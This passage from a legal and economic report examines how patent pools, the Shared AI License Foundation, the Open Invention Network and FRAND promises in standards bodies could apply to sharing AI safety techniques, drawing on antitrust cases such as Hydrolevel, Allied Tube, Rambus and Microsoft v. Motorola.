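| MPEG-2 video (1997) | Those technically necessary to follow the standard | MPEG LA, an agent the owners formed | By number of patents |
| DVD, three owners (1998) | Those "necessary (as a practical matter)" | Philips, one of the owners | In shares they negotiated |
| DVD, six owners (1999) | Those that products must infringe, or that have "no realistic alternative" | Toshiba, one of the owners | By number of patents, adjusted for age |
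| 3G mobile (2002) | Those essential to one particular 3G technology | Each owner, on standard terms or its own | No common fund, since owners license individually |
| Avanci 5G (2020) | Those that nobody can avoid "on technical grounds" | Avanci, which owns no patents | By points |

All five limit the arrangement to essential patents, because a product that follows the standard needs every one of them and none can substitute for another. Klein (1998), in *Response To Koninklijke Philips Electronics, N.V.'s, Sony Corporation Of Japan's And Pioneer*, used an example to explain the danger of a looser rule. Suppose there are several patented ways to put a DVD in its case, and a disc maker needs only one. Including two of them in the pool ends the competition between their owners, and including even one gives disc makers, who have already paid for that method, little reason to buy a better one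 from outside the pool.

Nineteen 3G companies had to redesign their plan for a single licensing platform because it covered five mobile technologies that competed with one another. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Clears Way for Formation of Wireless Telecommunications Patent Platforms* (2002), they won clearance after splitting it into five largely independent platforms. These could share some administrative work, such as checking patents, but had to set royalties separately. Cleary Gottlieb's *Commission clears 3G patent pooling platform* describes how the European Commission asked for the same separation.

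Owners have an interest in calling their own patents essential, so the Department of Justice wants an independent expert to decide which patents qualify. The department's *Justice Department Approves Proposal for Joint Licensing of Patents* (1997) reports that the MPEG-2 expert and an assistant reviewed about 8,000 patent abstracts and 800 American patents. In the 1998 DVD pool, the three owners hired the expert themselves, and Klein called this mechanism "flawed". He accepted it only because the owners had promised in writing that the expert's pay and chances of future work would not depend on his conclusions.

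The six owners of the second DVD pool set stronger safeguards for the expert's review of patents. The Department of Justice's *Response To Hitachi, Ltd.'s, Matsushita Electric Industrial Co., Ltd.'s, Mitsubishi Electric Corporation's* (1999) explains that they made the expert's decisions final, paid the expert by the hour and required a new review of every patent every four years. They also divided royalties partly by the number of patents each owner held in the pool, so each owner gained when the expert rejected another owner's patent. Avanci does not have every patent reviewed. Delrahim accepted this because the pool might hold tens of thousands of patents, but he noted that a smaller pool might not be able to justify skipping the review on those grounds.

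The pools also had to be open to all interested licensees on non-discriminatory terms, which stops members from using their patents to shut out a competitor. Each owner had to remain free to license its patents separately. Delrahim admitted that owners might not use this freedom, and wrote that he would be concerned if they secretly agreed not to. An industry lawyer quoted in the 2007 report had already called the chance of negotiating separate licences "more illusory than real".

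In both DVD pools, a grant-back clause required licensees to license their own essential patents to the pool's patent owners and to other licensees on reasonable terms. Without it, a disc maker could use everybody else's patents and then demand a very high price for its own. The department accepted these clauses because they covered only essential patents. A broader clause might discourage invention by requiring licensees to share their other improvements too.

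A pool that charges by the unit has to know how many units each licensee sells, and competitors could use those figures to coordinate prices. MPEG LA and Avanci therefore keep the figures from the patent owners. Toshiba ran the second DVD pool and also made DVD players, so it had to set up internal barriers between its licensing staff and the rest of the company. The low royalties also reassured the department. At 5 cents a disc in the first DVD pool and 7.5 cents in the second, they were too small a part of the cost to help manufacturers fix the price of discs.

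Even after the letters, Cournot's problem remained between the two DVD pools, though it had disappeared among the owners within each pool. Both pools covered the same standard, so anyone who made DVD players needed a licence from each, and each pool set its price separately. In 1999 the minimum royalties were $7 to one pool and $4 to the other.

A pool can remain in dispute even after a favourable letter. In October 2022, 28 former enforcement officials, professors and public interest advocates asked the department to reconsider its view of Avanci. Their *Avanci Business Review Letter* (2022) argued that the pool and its owners had incentives to "act in lockstep" at the expense of carmakers. A group that included former judges and government officials replied in *Letter to AAG Kanter re SEPs and Patent Pools* (2022) that the department's approach had been "legally sound and evidence-based".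 A pool can also be lawful without meeting every condition. In the 2007 report, the agencies promised to look at a pool's actual effect on competition and not to condemn it just because it lacks one safeguard.

### The European safe harbour

The EU has turned similar conditions into a formal safe harbour. According to the European Commission's *Technology licensing agreements* (2026), it adopted a new regulation on technology licensing on 16 April 2026, together with the guidelines, and the regulation replaced the 2014 version on 1 May. Cooley's *Europe's New Tech-Licensing Rules* (2026) describes the reform as a "careful spring cleaning" that leaves the underlying logic alone. The regulation itself exempts many ordinary licences but not pools. For a pool, the members have to rely on the guidelines, under which it generally falls outside the prohibition in Article 101(1) if it meets eight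 conditions:

1. Any interested owner of relevant technology can take part in creating the pool.
2. The pool tells current and potential licensees which technologies it contains.
3. Safeguards ensure that it contains only essential technologies, and it discloses how it decides what is essential.
4. Members exchange sensitive information, such as prices and output, only as far as the pool needs it.
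5. Owners license their technology to the pool on a non-exclusive basis.
6. The pool licenses all potential licensees on FRAND terms and does not charge them twice for the same technology.
7. Owners and licensees can challenge whether a technology is valid or essential.
8. Owners and licensees can develop competing products and technology.

The duties to disclose the pool's contents and its method of assessing them are new, as is the rule against charging twice. The safe harbour applies regardless of the members' market position, which would help the leading AI developers because together they have a very large share of their market.

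A pool that includes useful but non-essential technology loses this protection, though it may still be lawful. The Commission would then ask why the members included that technology, whether owners can license separately, and whether licensees can get only part of the package at a lower price. American officials care less about partial licences. In their 2007 report, they saw no general problem with an all-or-nothing licence if the owners could also license their patents individually.

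### Applying the conditions to AI safety patents

The rule on essential patents would be the hardest for a pool of AI safety patents to meet. An engineer can check whether a DVD player can read a disc without using a particular patent, because a published standard specifies how the disc works. No comparable standard specifies how to stop a model from explaining how to make a nerve agent. A developer can filter the questions or the answers, watch for suspicious accounts, or train the model to refuse, and a patent on one of these methods does not block the others.

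The European guidelines partly solve this problem, because they also count a technology as essential if a particular product or process requires it, even where there is no standard. Whether a patent is essential then depends on how the members describe the process. If they call it "preventing help with nerve agents", almost no patent is essential. If they describe one design in detail, such as a small model that scores each sentence of an answer and cuts the answer off above a certain score, several patents might be essential. The members could publish that design and ask an expert to check each patent against it. But the pool would then cover only one way of building a filter, and developers who preferred another design would get little from it.

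Whether two safeguards are substitutes may depend on how they fail. Suppose a filter that reads a model's answers and a monitor that looks for signs of danger in the model's internal activity each stop 90% of dangerous requests. If their failures are unrelated, together they stop 99%, and a careful developer would want both. If they miss the same 10%, the second adds nothing, and the two are substitutes. The Commission treats partly substitutable technologies as complements where licensees are likely to want both because they work better together. Pool members would therefore need test results to show that their safeguards belong in the same pool, and would have to repeat the tests as attackers found new methods. Even then, a small developer that could afford to run only one safeguard would see the two as substitutes.

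If the tests showed that two safeguards were substitutes, the members could create a separate pool for each, with its own royalties, as the 3G companies did. This would preserve competition between the safeguards. But separate pools would require more paperwork and may not be worth the trouble for a few patents.

An independent expert would be hard to find, since many of the people who understand these safeguards have worked for the leading developers or depend on contracts with them. The Commission gives less weight to experts with such connections. A safety pool would probably be small enough for the expert to review every patent, so its members could not give Avanci's reason for checking only some. A review every four years, as in the second DVD pool, would be much too slow for AI.

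Open licensing suits a safety pool's purpose, and it is safe for patents because their contents are already public. It is riskier for know-how, which the European rules also treat as a technology. If the members added the examples they had used to train a filter, they would have to offer them to all potential licensees to stay within the safe harbour, and those could include someone who wanted to defeat the filter. The members would do better to keep sensitive know-how out of the pool and share it through separate contracts. Once the pool had a published design, a narrow grant-back would be easy to write because it could cover only the patents needed to follow that design.

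Royalties would raise the problem of commercial data again. If the pool charged by the number of requests a safeguard screened, its administrator would learn how heavily customers used each developer's models, which is information rivals would value. A flat annual fee or free licensing would avoid collecting these figures. Free licensing would also remove the danger that a pool of substitutes would push royalties up. But an agreement to charge nothing is still an agreement about price, and a start-up that sells safety filters could complain that the largest developers were jointly giving away a competing product.

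## The Shared AI License Foundation and the limits of a patent licence

A few AI developers already license patents to one another royalty-free. Anthropic, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and the drug company Genentech launched the Shared AI License Foundation (SAIL) on 8 April 2026, after about a year of preparation. They aimed to avoid patent lawsuits, and the licence covers a safety technique only if it falls within the agreed field.

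### What the members license to each other

The Shared AI License Foundation (2026) started with nine participants. The five founders sit on its board, eBay and TD Bank Group observe board meetings, and the payments company Block and the design software company Figma are ordinary members. Jamster Capital runs the foundation day to day. Jamster's founder, John Amster, also co-founded RPX, which buys patents so that nobody can use them to sue its clients.

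Every member licenses its patents in the agreed field to all the others. According to CMS's *Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models* (2026), the licence is worldwide, royalty-free and non-exclusive, so an owner can still license the same patent to anyone else. Members cannot transfer their licences or grant sublicences. A start-up that downloads one of Meta's open models and retrains it may therefore need its own licence to IBM's patents. Membership costs $25,000 a year, with discounts for smaller companies.

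The licence covers foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks, and the software that enables them, including training software. *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership* (Scherer, 2026) lists four exclusions: hardware, user applications, user interfaces and domain-specific versions of a foundation model. If Anthropic patented a faster way to train a model and a screen on which programmers review a model's changes to their code, Microsoft could use the training method but would need a separate licence for the screen.

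Commentators disagree about whether SAIL is a patent pool. CMS calls it one, and Marks & Clerk's *SAIL Foundation* compares it with the pools for video and mobile phone standards. The foundation calls itself a "shared patent commons", and Scherer distinguishes it from a pool because members pay a fee instead of royalties. In the broad sense SAIL is a pool, since several owners license their patents together. But the pools that the Justice Department cleared had a technical standard that determined which patents were essential, and SAIL has none. Its licence can therefore cover patents on competing ways of training a model as well as patents that a developer needs together. Including competing patents matters less than in an ordinary pool, because SAIL's members charge each other nothing.

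### Who owns the patents and who stayed out

The foundation says its members have filed or acquired more than 33,000 patent families (groups of patents that protect one invention in different countries) since 2019. It does not say that the licence covers all of them, and most of its members' patents probably fall outside the licence's field.

Scherer used data from LexisNexis, a sister company of the news service MLex, to estimate each member's contribution. IBM owns about 60.2% of the patents that qualify for the licence, Microsoft 31.7% and Anthropic 0.3%. But Anthropic contributes about 41% of its patent portfolio, compared with 4.3% for IBM, 3% for Microsoft and 1.7% for Meta. Block, Figma and Genentech have patented little in the field, so they are mainly paying for protection.

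The exchange looks good for Anthropic because IBM and Microsoft can no longer sue it over most of the technology in its models. The 41% figure overstates what Anthropic gives up, since it can still enforce those patents against companies outside SAIL.

Those outsiders include OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and xAI. Amazon, which also has many AI patents, has not joined either. Google's absence matters most because Google holds a patent on the transformer, the design behind almost every large language model. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Scherer that several leading companies want to keep their tools proprietary because they are already doing well. No Chinese developer has joined. Linda Biel of Jamster said SAIL had not ruled them out but did not want to admit companies with "a history of not respecting IP rights".

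*Microsoft's Choi says AI needs new IP playbook* (Scherer, 2026) reports that SAIL was still looking for members at the end of May, and that Microsoft regards SAIL as one of several tools it needs to manage intellectual property in AI.

### The Linux model

Biel told Scherer that SAIL was modelled on the Open Invention Network (OIN), which protects users of Linux from patent suits. Linux is an operating system that runs most of the world's servers, and anyone may use, copy and change its code. A group of companies led by IBM set up OIN in 2005 because a successful patent claim against Linux could have taken those freedoms away.

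The Open Invention Network (OIN) buys patents and licenses them to its members free of royalties. In exchange, each member licenses its own patents to all the others, but only for use in the "Linux System", a published list of software packages. Google and Sony are both members, so Google could not sue Sony for running Linux in a television but could still sue over a camera lens.

Open Invention Network's *OIN 2.0 License Agreement* sets out what happens when a member breaks the peace or wants to leave:

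- **Suing another member.** A member that sues another over the Linux System loses its licence to OIN's patents the same day. It also seems to lose its licences from the other members, because those extend only to companies that still have a licence from OIN.
- **Suing over a similar product.** If one member sues another over a product that does much the same job as Linux, the defendant can suspend its own licence to the attacker until a court dismisses the case.
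- **Leaving.** A member can limit its participation on 30 days' notice. Existing members keep their licences to its patents, including any it obtains in the following year. It keeps its own licence to OIN's patents only for products it was already selling.
- **Selling a patent.** The buyer must accept the licences that the seller has already granted.

SAIL has its own agreement, and its members did not have to copy these terms. The rule on sales can help protect a network's members from companies that make no products and earn their money by suing those that do. Such companies have no reason to join, since they don't need anyone's licence. But Open Invention Network's *Facts at a Glance* says that 87% of these companies' patents originally came from operating companies. If the original owner was a member, the other members keep their licences after the sale.

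OIN has also helped members that were sued. Parloff (2013), in *Amid the patent wars, a powerful pact of non-aggression*, recounts that when Microsoft sued the software company Salesforce in 2010, partly over its use of Linux, OIN gave Salesforce two patents, apparently so that it could countersue. The case settled soon afterwards, though the patents may not have been the reason. Microsoft has since joined OIN. The software company Oracle effectively withdrew in March 2012, while it was suing Google over Android, which is based on Linux. OIN's members kept their licences to the patents Oracle had contributed up to then.

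According to Parloff, Open Invention Network (OIN) had 32 licensees in February 2008 and more than 500 by the end of 2012. OIN reported more than 1,700 in 2015 and now has more than 4,100, which together own over three million patents and applications. Each new member makes joining more attractive to the next. Nine companies would need 36 separate contracts to license each other, while 4,100 would need about 8.4 million.

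OIN was also free for its first 20 years. In January 2026, it began charging larger companies for protection of newly added software (Open Invention Network, 2026). Companies with more than $500 million in revenue pay $24,000 a year, and those with less than $10 million pay nothing. SAIL, which has nine members, charges about the same as OIN's top rate. Any large AI developer can easily afford that. OIN puts the cost of a litigation threat at $2.3 million to $4 million, so SAIL's fee would pay for itself if joining cut a member's yearly chance of such a dispute by about one percentage point. It will be harder to persuade companies with valuable patents to give up the right to use them against rivals.

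Google and Amazon both signed OIN's new agreement in January but are not members of SAIL. They probably lose little by giving up patent suits over Linux, because they build on it and neither can sell it as an exclusive product. Foundation models are different because the companies compete to sell them. OIN has also been cautious about AI. It added some machine-learning software to its list (Open Invention Network, 2022), but *OIN Community Members Gain Access to More Patents* (Open Invention Network, 2024) reports that it left AI out of the next update.

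### Promises that a company makes alone

A company can also promise on its own not to enforce its patents. OpenAI has said it will use its patents only defensively. Google's *Open Patent Non-Assertion Pledge* lets anyone use certain Google patents in free or open-source software. In 2014 Tesla announced it would not sue anyone who used its technology "in good faith".

A company that makes such a promise alone runs almost no antitrust risk, as when it publishes a safety tool. The promise can also be broader than SAIL. OpenAI's promise is not limited to foundation models, and rivals can benefit from it without paying a fee.

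However, a rival cannot rely on such a promise as safely as on a licence. Newcomer, in *Building on the Tesla Approach to Patents*, notes that Tesla offered few specifics. The word "defensive" in OpenAI's promise is also vague, and OpenAI might use it to describe a patent suit against a company that had copied its models through distillation. A rival that had built a product in reliance on the promise could ask a court to enforce it, but would have to argue about what the promise meant and whether the rival had relied on it. The law professors Jason Schultz and Jennifer Urban therefore set out to write a standard licence that companies could adopt instead. A one-sided promise also gets its maker nothing in return, so OpenAI's promise does not protect it from patent suits by IBM.

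### Which safety techniques fall within the licence

SAIL's founders announced it as a way to speed up the development of foundation models, without mentioning making them safer. The licence covers methods that make models more capable as well as those that make them safer. Anyone who thinks AI development is already moving too fast could reasonably think SAIL makes the problem worse.

The licence clearly covers some safety techniques. If IBM patented a way of training a model to refuse dangerous requests, for example, Anthropic and Microsoft could use it without fear of a lawsuit, because the licence's field includes methods of training foundation models.

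The nerve-agent filter is harder to classify. If IBM's patent claimed a general method of scoring each sentence of a model's answer and cutting the answer off above a certain score, the method would probably count as enabling software. If the patent instead claimed a filter that looks for particular chemicals and reaction steps, IBM could argue that the filter was a domain-specific use and outside the licence. The licence could therefore cover one filter but not another that prevents the same attack, because of how a lawyer worded the patents.

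Other safeguards fall more clearly outside the licence. A chip that blocks stolen models from running is hardware. A screen for approving an AI agent's payments is a user interface, and a check that stops a medical chatbot from recommending a fatal dose is domain-specific. The members presumably excluded these areas to protect the features that distinguish their products. But many accidents happen in these areas, when people use a model or it controls a machine, so many safeguards belong there.

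SAIL's members could widen the field to cover all safety techniques, but they would then have to define safety. A method that stops a coding agent from deleting files makes the agent both safer and a better product. OIN avoids most disputes over definitions by listing the software it covers. SAIL could likewise publish a list of safety techniques, covered wherever in a product they operate, and add new ones as developers invent them.

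### Permission without know-how

A larger problem, however well the field is drafted, is that a patent licence gives rivals permission to use a technique but no code, data or advice. CMS points out that members must deal with copyright and other rights separately.

Suppose Microsoft builds IBM's filter. It has permission under SAIL and can read the patent, but its first version wrongly blocks one in 200 harmless answers. On a service that gives ten million harmless answers a day, that would be 50,000 mistakes, and Microsoft might loosen the filter until it also missed real attacks. IBM's engineers may have spent months collecting examples that prevent these errors, but the patent licence does not oblige them to share the examples or explain how they chose them.

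Licences can cover more than patents. Carnegie Mellon (2024) lists trade secrets and know-how separately from patents in its template for licensing university technology. But rivals who shared such material would have to keep it from outsiders, and Mayer Brown (2025) warns that the general secrecy practices a company had before it used AI may not be enough. If IBM explained how its filter works to every member of SAIL without a confidentiality agreement, IBM could lose legal protection for the secret.

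Patent licences matter little for many safety techniques, because companies either publish them or keep them secret. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI systems on people's judgments of which of two behaviours was better. Working from the paper with their own engineers, other developers built on the method to make chatbots follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A licence can remove the risk of a patent suit over a published technique, but rivals learn nothing new from it.

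A secret technique normally has no patent to license. Patent offices usually publish an application 18 months after the company files it, by which time AI developers may have replaced their models several times. Mayer Brown also notes that some components of AI systems are difficult to patent. SAIL could encourage secrecy. If its licence covers members' future patents, as OIN's does, a member that patents a new safeguard cannot stop the other members from using it. The member might prefer to keep the safeguard secret, although it would then have no patent to use against Google or OpenAI.

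SAIL therefore helps safety mainly when a developer knows how to build a safeguard but doesn't build it because another member owns the patent. This situation may become more common as companies patent more of their work, but patent rights are a small part of what rivals could usefully share.

Developers can choose to share working material. In October 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which hosts open projects for building AI agents, announced four new projects with contributions from Alibaba, Anthropic, Hugging Face and OpenAI, although OpenAI has not joined SAIL's patent licence. Mondaq's *AI Drives Need for New Open Source Licenses* describes OpenMDW, a licence that a developer can attach to the model files it releases. Anyone who sues claiming that the files infringe their patents loses the right to use the files, unless they were sued first. A company that released a safety filter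 under OpenMDW would give its rivals both the filter and permission to use it. But attackers could download the filter too, so open release would not suit a company's best safeguards.

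## Standards bodies and the promise of fair licensing terms

SAIL's members license patents to one another without agreeing on how anyone should build a safeguard. In a standards body, engineers from competing companies first agree on a common design or test, and the body then asks whoever owns patents on it to promise licences. Wi-Fi and the code that governs wiring in American buildings both came about this way. Several groups are now writing AI standards, some of which deal with safety.

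### How a standard is made

Suppose a developer wants other companies to adopt its design for a nerve-agent filter. It sends a proposal to a standards body, which passes it to a committee of experts, most of them volunteers whose employers make such products. The committee compares the design with the alternatives and revises the draft, often for years.

A standards body asks participants to disclose any patents that the standard might require, and asks the owners to make a promise about licensing them. A US federal appeals court described the usual policy in *Microsoft Corp. v. Motorola, Inc.* (2015). At the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), whose standards include video formats, an owner must agree to negotiate licences with everyone on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. If it refuses, the standard cannot include anything that depends on its patent. American courts call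 this a RAND promise, while Europeans add "fair" and call it FRAND, but the two mean the same thing. An owner can also promise to license its patents for free.

The committee then votes, and a higher body usually has to confirm the result. At JEDEC, which sets standards for computer memory, the board makes the final decision. In 1980, an expert panel at the US National Fire Protection Association approved a change to its electrical code, which then went to a vote of all members attending the annual meeting. Companies can usually ignore a published standard, but they may lose sales if customers, insurers or governments insist on it.

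### Hold-up and hold-out

Until the committee chooses a design, a patent owner has to compete with the alternatives. If a patented filter would save a developer $100,000 compared with an unpatented one that works equally well, the developer would pay at most that much for a licence. Once the patented filter is part of the standard, and the developer has built it into its models and passed its customers' safety tests, switching to the alternative might cost a further $3 million. The owner could then demand almost $3.1 million, although the invention is no better than before. Lawyers call this hold-up, and it gets worse if many owners do it at once, because their combined demands can exceed the value of the product.

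In hold-out, a developer takes advantage of the patent owner by using the patented filter, ignoring the owner's letters and waiting to see whether the owner will sue. If a fair licence costs $100,000 and a lawsuit would cost the owner $2 million, the owner may never sue. Even if the owner sues and wins, the developer might have to pay only the fee it should have paid at the start.

A FRAND promise limits hold-up because the owner must license anyone who agrees to pay a reasonable royalty, including competitors. It should also limit hold-out, because it entitles the owner to that royalty, and a user that refuses reasonable terms can lose the promise's protection. However, the promise also makes it harder for the owner to get an injunction, a court order to stop using the invention. Users who are holding out fear an injunction more than a royalty bill, so the promise limits hold-up more than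 hold-out.

### How companies have misused standards

In 1971 a small company called Hydrolevel, which sold a device that shut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low, had just won an important customer from the leading supplier, McDonnell & Miller. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982), a vice president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice chairman of the society's (ASME's) subcommittee that interpreted part of its boiler code, which 46 states had adopted. He and the subcommittee's chairman drafted a letter asking whether a device with a time delay, like Hydrolevel's, met the code, and they worded it to get a negative answer. The chairman then wrote the answer himself and treated it as "unofficial", which let him avoid showing it to the rest of the subcommittee. An ASME employee signed it without checking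 it.

The reply warned that the water might fall to a dangerous level during the delay. But a device with a delay could still cut off the fuel in time if it was mounted high enough on the boiler. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen nevertheless told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code. After a newspaper reported the story, ASME investigated and cleared everyone. The vice president's part in the letter became public only when he testified to the Senate in 1975. By the time of the trial, Hydrolevel had sold its assets for salvage.

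The Court held that ASME was liable even if it had gained nothing from the scheme and never approved it. It reasoned that only ASME could introduce checks on everyone who spoke in its name, and that the threat of damages would give it a reason to do so. The majority left some room for honest mistakes, noting that nobody had challenged a good-faith interpretation based on reasonable safety grounds. The three dissenting justices pointed out that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone, and that one fraudulent answer had exposed the whole organisation to a potentially crippling claim. The case later settled for $4.75 million.

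Steel companies manipulated a vote to keep a competing material out of a safety standard. The National Fire Protection Association's electrical code allowed builders to run wires through steel tubing, and in 1980 one of the association's panels approved a proposal to allow plastic tubing as well. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the largest maker of steel tubing and its allies spent more than $100,000 to have 230 recruits join the association and vote against the proposal. The recruits included a sales director's wife, and group leaders with walkie-talkies told them where to sit and when to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

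The jury found that the steel company had broken none of the association's rules and had acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic was unsafe. That belief had some scientific basis, because burning plastic might give off toxic fumes in a tall building. The jury still found that the company had subverted the process, and awarded the plastic manufacturer $3.8 million before trebling. The company argued that its conduct was lobbying, which antitrust law protects, because so many state and local governments copied the code into law. The Supreme Court disagreed, since the association was a private body and some voters had a financial interest in keeping a competitor out. The association allowed plastic in low buildings in 1984 and in all buildings in 1987.

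In the third case, a member allegedly kept quiet about its patents. Rambus, which designs memory technology and earns its money from licences, belonged to JEDEC from 1992 to 1996, while JEDEC was working on standards for memory chips. From 1999 Rambus told manufacturers they needed licences because the standards used four of its technologies. About 90% of production came to follow those standards, so manufacturers had little choice. In 2006 the FTC decided that Rambus had deliberately misled JEDEC. It later capped royalties for three years, at 0.25% for chips that followed the older standard and 0.5% for those that followed the newer one, and banned royalties after that.

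An appeals court set aside the FTC's order in *Rambus Inc. v. F.T.C.* (2008). The FTC had concluded that, if Rambus had been open, JEDEC would either have chosen other technologies or have demanded a RAND promise, but it could not say which. The court was willing to assume that keeping JEDEC from choosing other technologies would have harmed competition. But it held that if JEDEC would have chosen the same technologies anyway, Rambus had only escaped a limit on its prices, and that a lawful monopolist does not break antitrust law merely by using deceit to charge more. The court also suggested that high royalties would attract competitors. *Rambus Ruling Overturned*, an article on the decision, calls that a "startling lack of understanding". The criticism seems fair, because a competing technology can hardly win customers with a lower price if almost every chip has to follow a standard that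 leaves it out.

The court also doubted that Rambus had broken JEDEC's rules. The rules called for members to disclose patents and pending applications but did not mention claims that a member was still planning to add, and former participants disagreed about whether members had to disclose those. The court reasoned that a standards body should define exactly what members must disclose, and when, if it wants competitors to share what they would normally guard as trade secrets. An outright lie is legally riskier than silence, because another appeals court had ruled in 2007, in a case between the chipmakers Broadcom and Qualcomm, that a deliberately false promise of RAND terms can violate antitrust law if a standards body relies on it.

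These cases explain many of the rules standards bodies now follow. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits US standards bodies, asks them to be open to everyone with a material interest, balance those interests, follow written procedures and allow appeals. For safety standards, its usual test of balance is that no single interest group should hold more than a third of the seats. On a 30-member committee about AI safety, model developers could have up to ten seats, and customers, independent evaluators, academics and others would share the rest. The *Allied Tube* verdict shows that a body also has to consider who could pack a vote with supporters, because following the written rules is no defence if the rules are too weak. A statute limits the damages a body faces if it does all this.

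European competition law sets similar conditions. Under guidelines the Commission revised in 2023, a standard normally falls outside Article 101(1) if anyone in the market can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to follow the standard, and everyone can access it on FRAND terms.

### What a vague promise costs

Neither the ITU nor the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which sets the Wi-Fi standard, provides a formula for a reasonable royalty. In October 2010 Motorola offered Microsoft licences to its patents on Wi-Fi and the H.264 video standard. It asked for 2.25% of the price of every Xbox console or Windows computer that used the patents. On a $200 console that would be $4.50, and if 45 patent owners each asked for the same share, the royalties would exceed the console's price. Microsoft sued the following month for breach of the RAND promise.

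The trial judge, James Robart, tried to reconstruct the deal that the two companies would have reached if both had respected the promise. He looked at what each of Motorola's 15 video patents and 11 Wi-Fi patents added to its standard, what alternatives existed, and how much the technology mattered to Microsoft's products. Jones Day's *Federal Judge Determines RAND Royalty Rate for Standards Essential Patents* (2013) gives the results:

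| Patents | Motorola's demand | Rate the court set | Range the court found reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 2.25% of the product's price | 0.555 cents a unit | 0.555 to 16.389 cents |
| Wi-Fi, in an Xbox | 2.25% of the product's price | 3.471 cents a unit | 0.8 to 19.5 cents |
| Wi-Fi, in other products | 2.25% of the product's price | 0.8 cents a unit | 0.8 to 19.5 cents |

For the video patents in a $200 console, Motorola demanded about 800 times the royalty the court set. The highest video royalty the court considered reasonable was about 30 times the lowest, so two honest companies could disagree widely about what the promise required.

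Accounts differ on how much Motorola sought from Microsoft. Dawn (2013) reports that Motorola had sought as much as $4 billion a year and that the judge set the amount at about $1.8 million. But Redmond Channel Partner's *Judge Sides with Microsoft vs Motorola* (2013) attributes a $4 billion estimate to Microsoft. Motorola had calculated net payments of $137 million a year for video and $36 million to $54 million for Wi-Fi. The court's figure was about 1% of Motorola's total.

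Working this out took 18 witnesses and a 207-page order. Motorola had meanwhile asked a German court for an injunction. Microsoft distributed Windows and the Xbox to all of Europe from Germany, so it moved its distribution centre to the Netherlands in case the court granted the injunction, which it later did. A jury awarded Microsoft $14.52 million, including $11.49 million for the move. The move alone cost more than six years of royalties at the court's rates. The appeals court upheld the award in July 2015, almost five years after Motorola's letters. The litigation did establish that any company using the standards could enforce Motorola's promises as contracts, even though Motorola had made them to the ITU and the IEEE.

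The EU's Court of Justice has tried to make the two sides negotiate before they sue. The Chinese company Huawei had gone to a German court for an injunction against ZTE, another Chinese company, over a patent on 4G phones. Article 102 of the EU treaty forbids a dominant company to abuse its position, and ZTE argued that Huawei was doing so. As EPLAW's *Huawei Technologies Co. Ltd v. ZTE Corp. and ZTE Deutschland GmbH* (2015) reports, the Court ruled that an owner that has promised FRAND terms may seek an injunction without abusing its position if it first takes certain steps. Cleary Gottlieb (2015) sets out the sequence:

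1. The owner tells the user which patent it is infringing.
2. The user says that it is willing to take a licence on FRAND terms.
3. The owner makes a detailed written offer.
4. The user replies promptly and in good faith, without delaying tactics.
5. If the user rejects the offer, it promptly makes a specific counter-offer in writing.
6. If they still disagree, a user that is already using the technology provides security for the royalties and keeps accounts of its use.
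7. The two sides may agree to let an independent third party set the royalty.

Steps two, four, five and six are meant to deter hold-out, because a user that skips them risks an injunction. But Slaughter and May's *Court of Justice provides further direction* points out that the Court did not elaborate on what counts as a delaying tactic. The sequence also leaves the parties, a court or an arbitrator to set the price.

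American agencies have had little success using antitrust law to enforce FRAND promises. In 2017 the FTC sued Qualcomm, which owned many patents essential to mobile standards and also sold the modem chips that connect phones to networks. Qualcomm refused to license those patents to competing chipmakers, and sold chips only to phone makers that had taken a patent licence. The FTC won at trial in 2019, but an appeals court reversed the judgment in 2020. The court held that Qualcomm had no antitrust duty to license its rivals, and that if it had broken a FRAND promise, the remedy lay in contract and patent law. After this ruling and *Rambus*, an AI developer facing an excessive demand from a patent owner would usually have to enforce the promise at its own expense.

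The European Commission tried to settle more of these questions in advance. In April 2023 it proposed a regulation under which owners would register their standard-essential patents with an EU agency, and experts would check whether a sample of them were really essential. Before most lawsuits, owners and users would have had to try conciliation over the royalty for up to nine months. Patent owners such as Nokia and Ericsson opposed the plan, while many companies that use such patents supported it. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of EU lawmakers agreeing on it.

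A standards body can avoid much of this by asking about the price earlier. In 2006 the Justice Department cleared a plan by VITA, which sets standards for a type of computer circuit board, to make members state the highest royalty they would charge before the committee chose a design. Members could then weigh price against quality while they could still choose another design, although the policy barred them from negotiating royalties as a group. If Motorola had named 2.25% before the committees voted, the committees could have looked for a way around its patents.

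Early disclosure would matter even more in AI because the technology changes so fast. If litigation over a safety filter took almost five years, the filter would probably be obsolete before the case ended.

### The bodies writing AI standards

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing standards to support the EU's AI Act at the European Commission's request. The standards cover areas including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Once the Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching requirements of the Act. Companies may prove compliance in other ways, but that would usually be harder, so these standards will have more force than most.

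CEN and CENELEC use much the same patent policy as the ITU. A patent owner declares whether it will license for free, license on reasonable terms or do neither. If it will do neither, the standard should not depend on its patent. CMS expects that these provisions could eventually produce standard-essential patents for AI. This is unlikely for now because most of the standards cover topics such as record-keeping and risk assessment, which don't require anyone to use a patented invention. A standard that specified how to detect an attack on a model might.

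MLCommons, a consortium whose members include Google, Meta and Microsoft, sets tests for AI models. Its AILuminate test, released in December 2024, sends a model thousands of prompts in 12 categories of hazard and grades its answers. Patents matter little here because the test consists mainly of questions and software. The risk resembles the one in *Hydrolevel*, since some members sell the models that the consortium grades. If a developer's employee decided how to score an unusual answer from a competitor's model, and the developer's sales staff then advertised the poor grade, a court would ask what safeguards MLCommons had. MLCommons could require employees of the companies concerned to recuse themselves, have a second person check each ruling, and publish the reasons for it.

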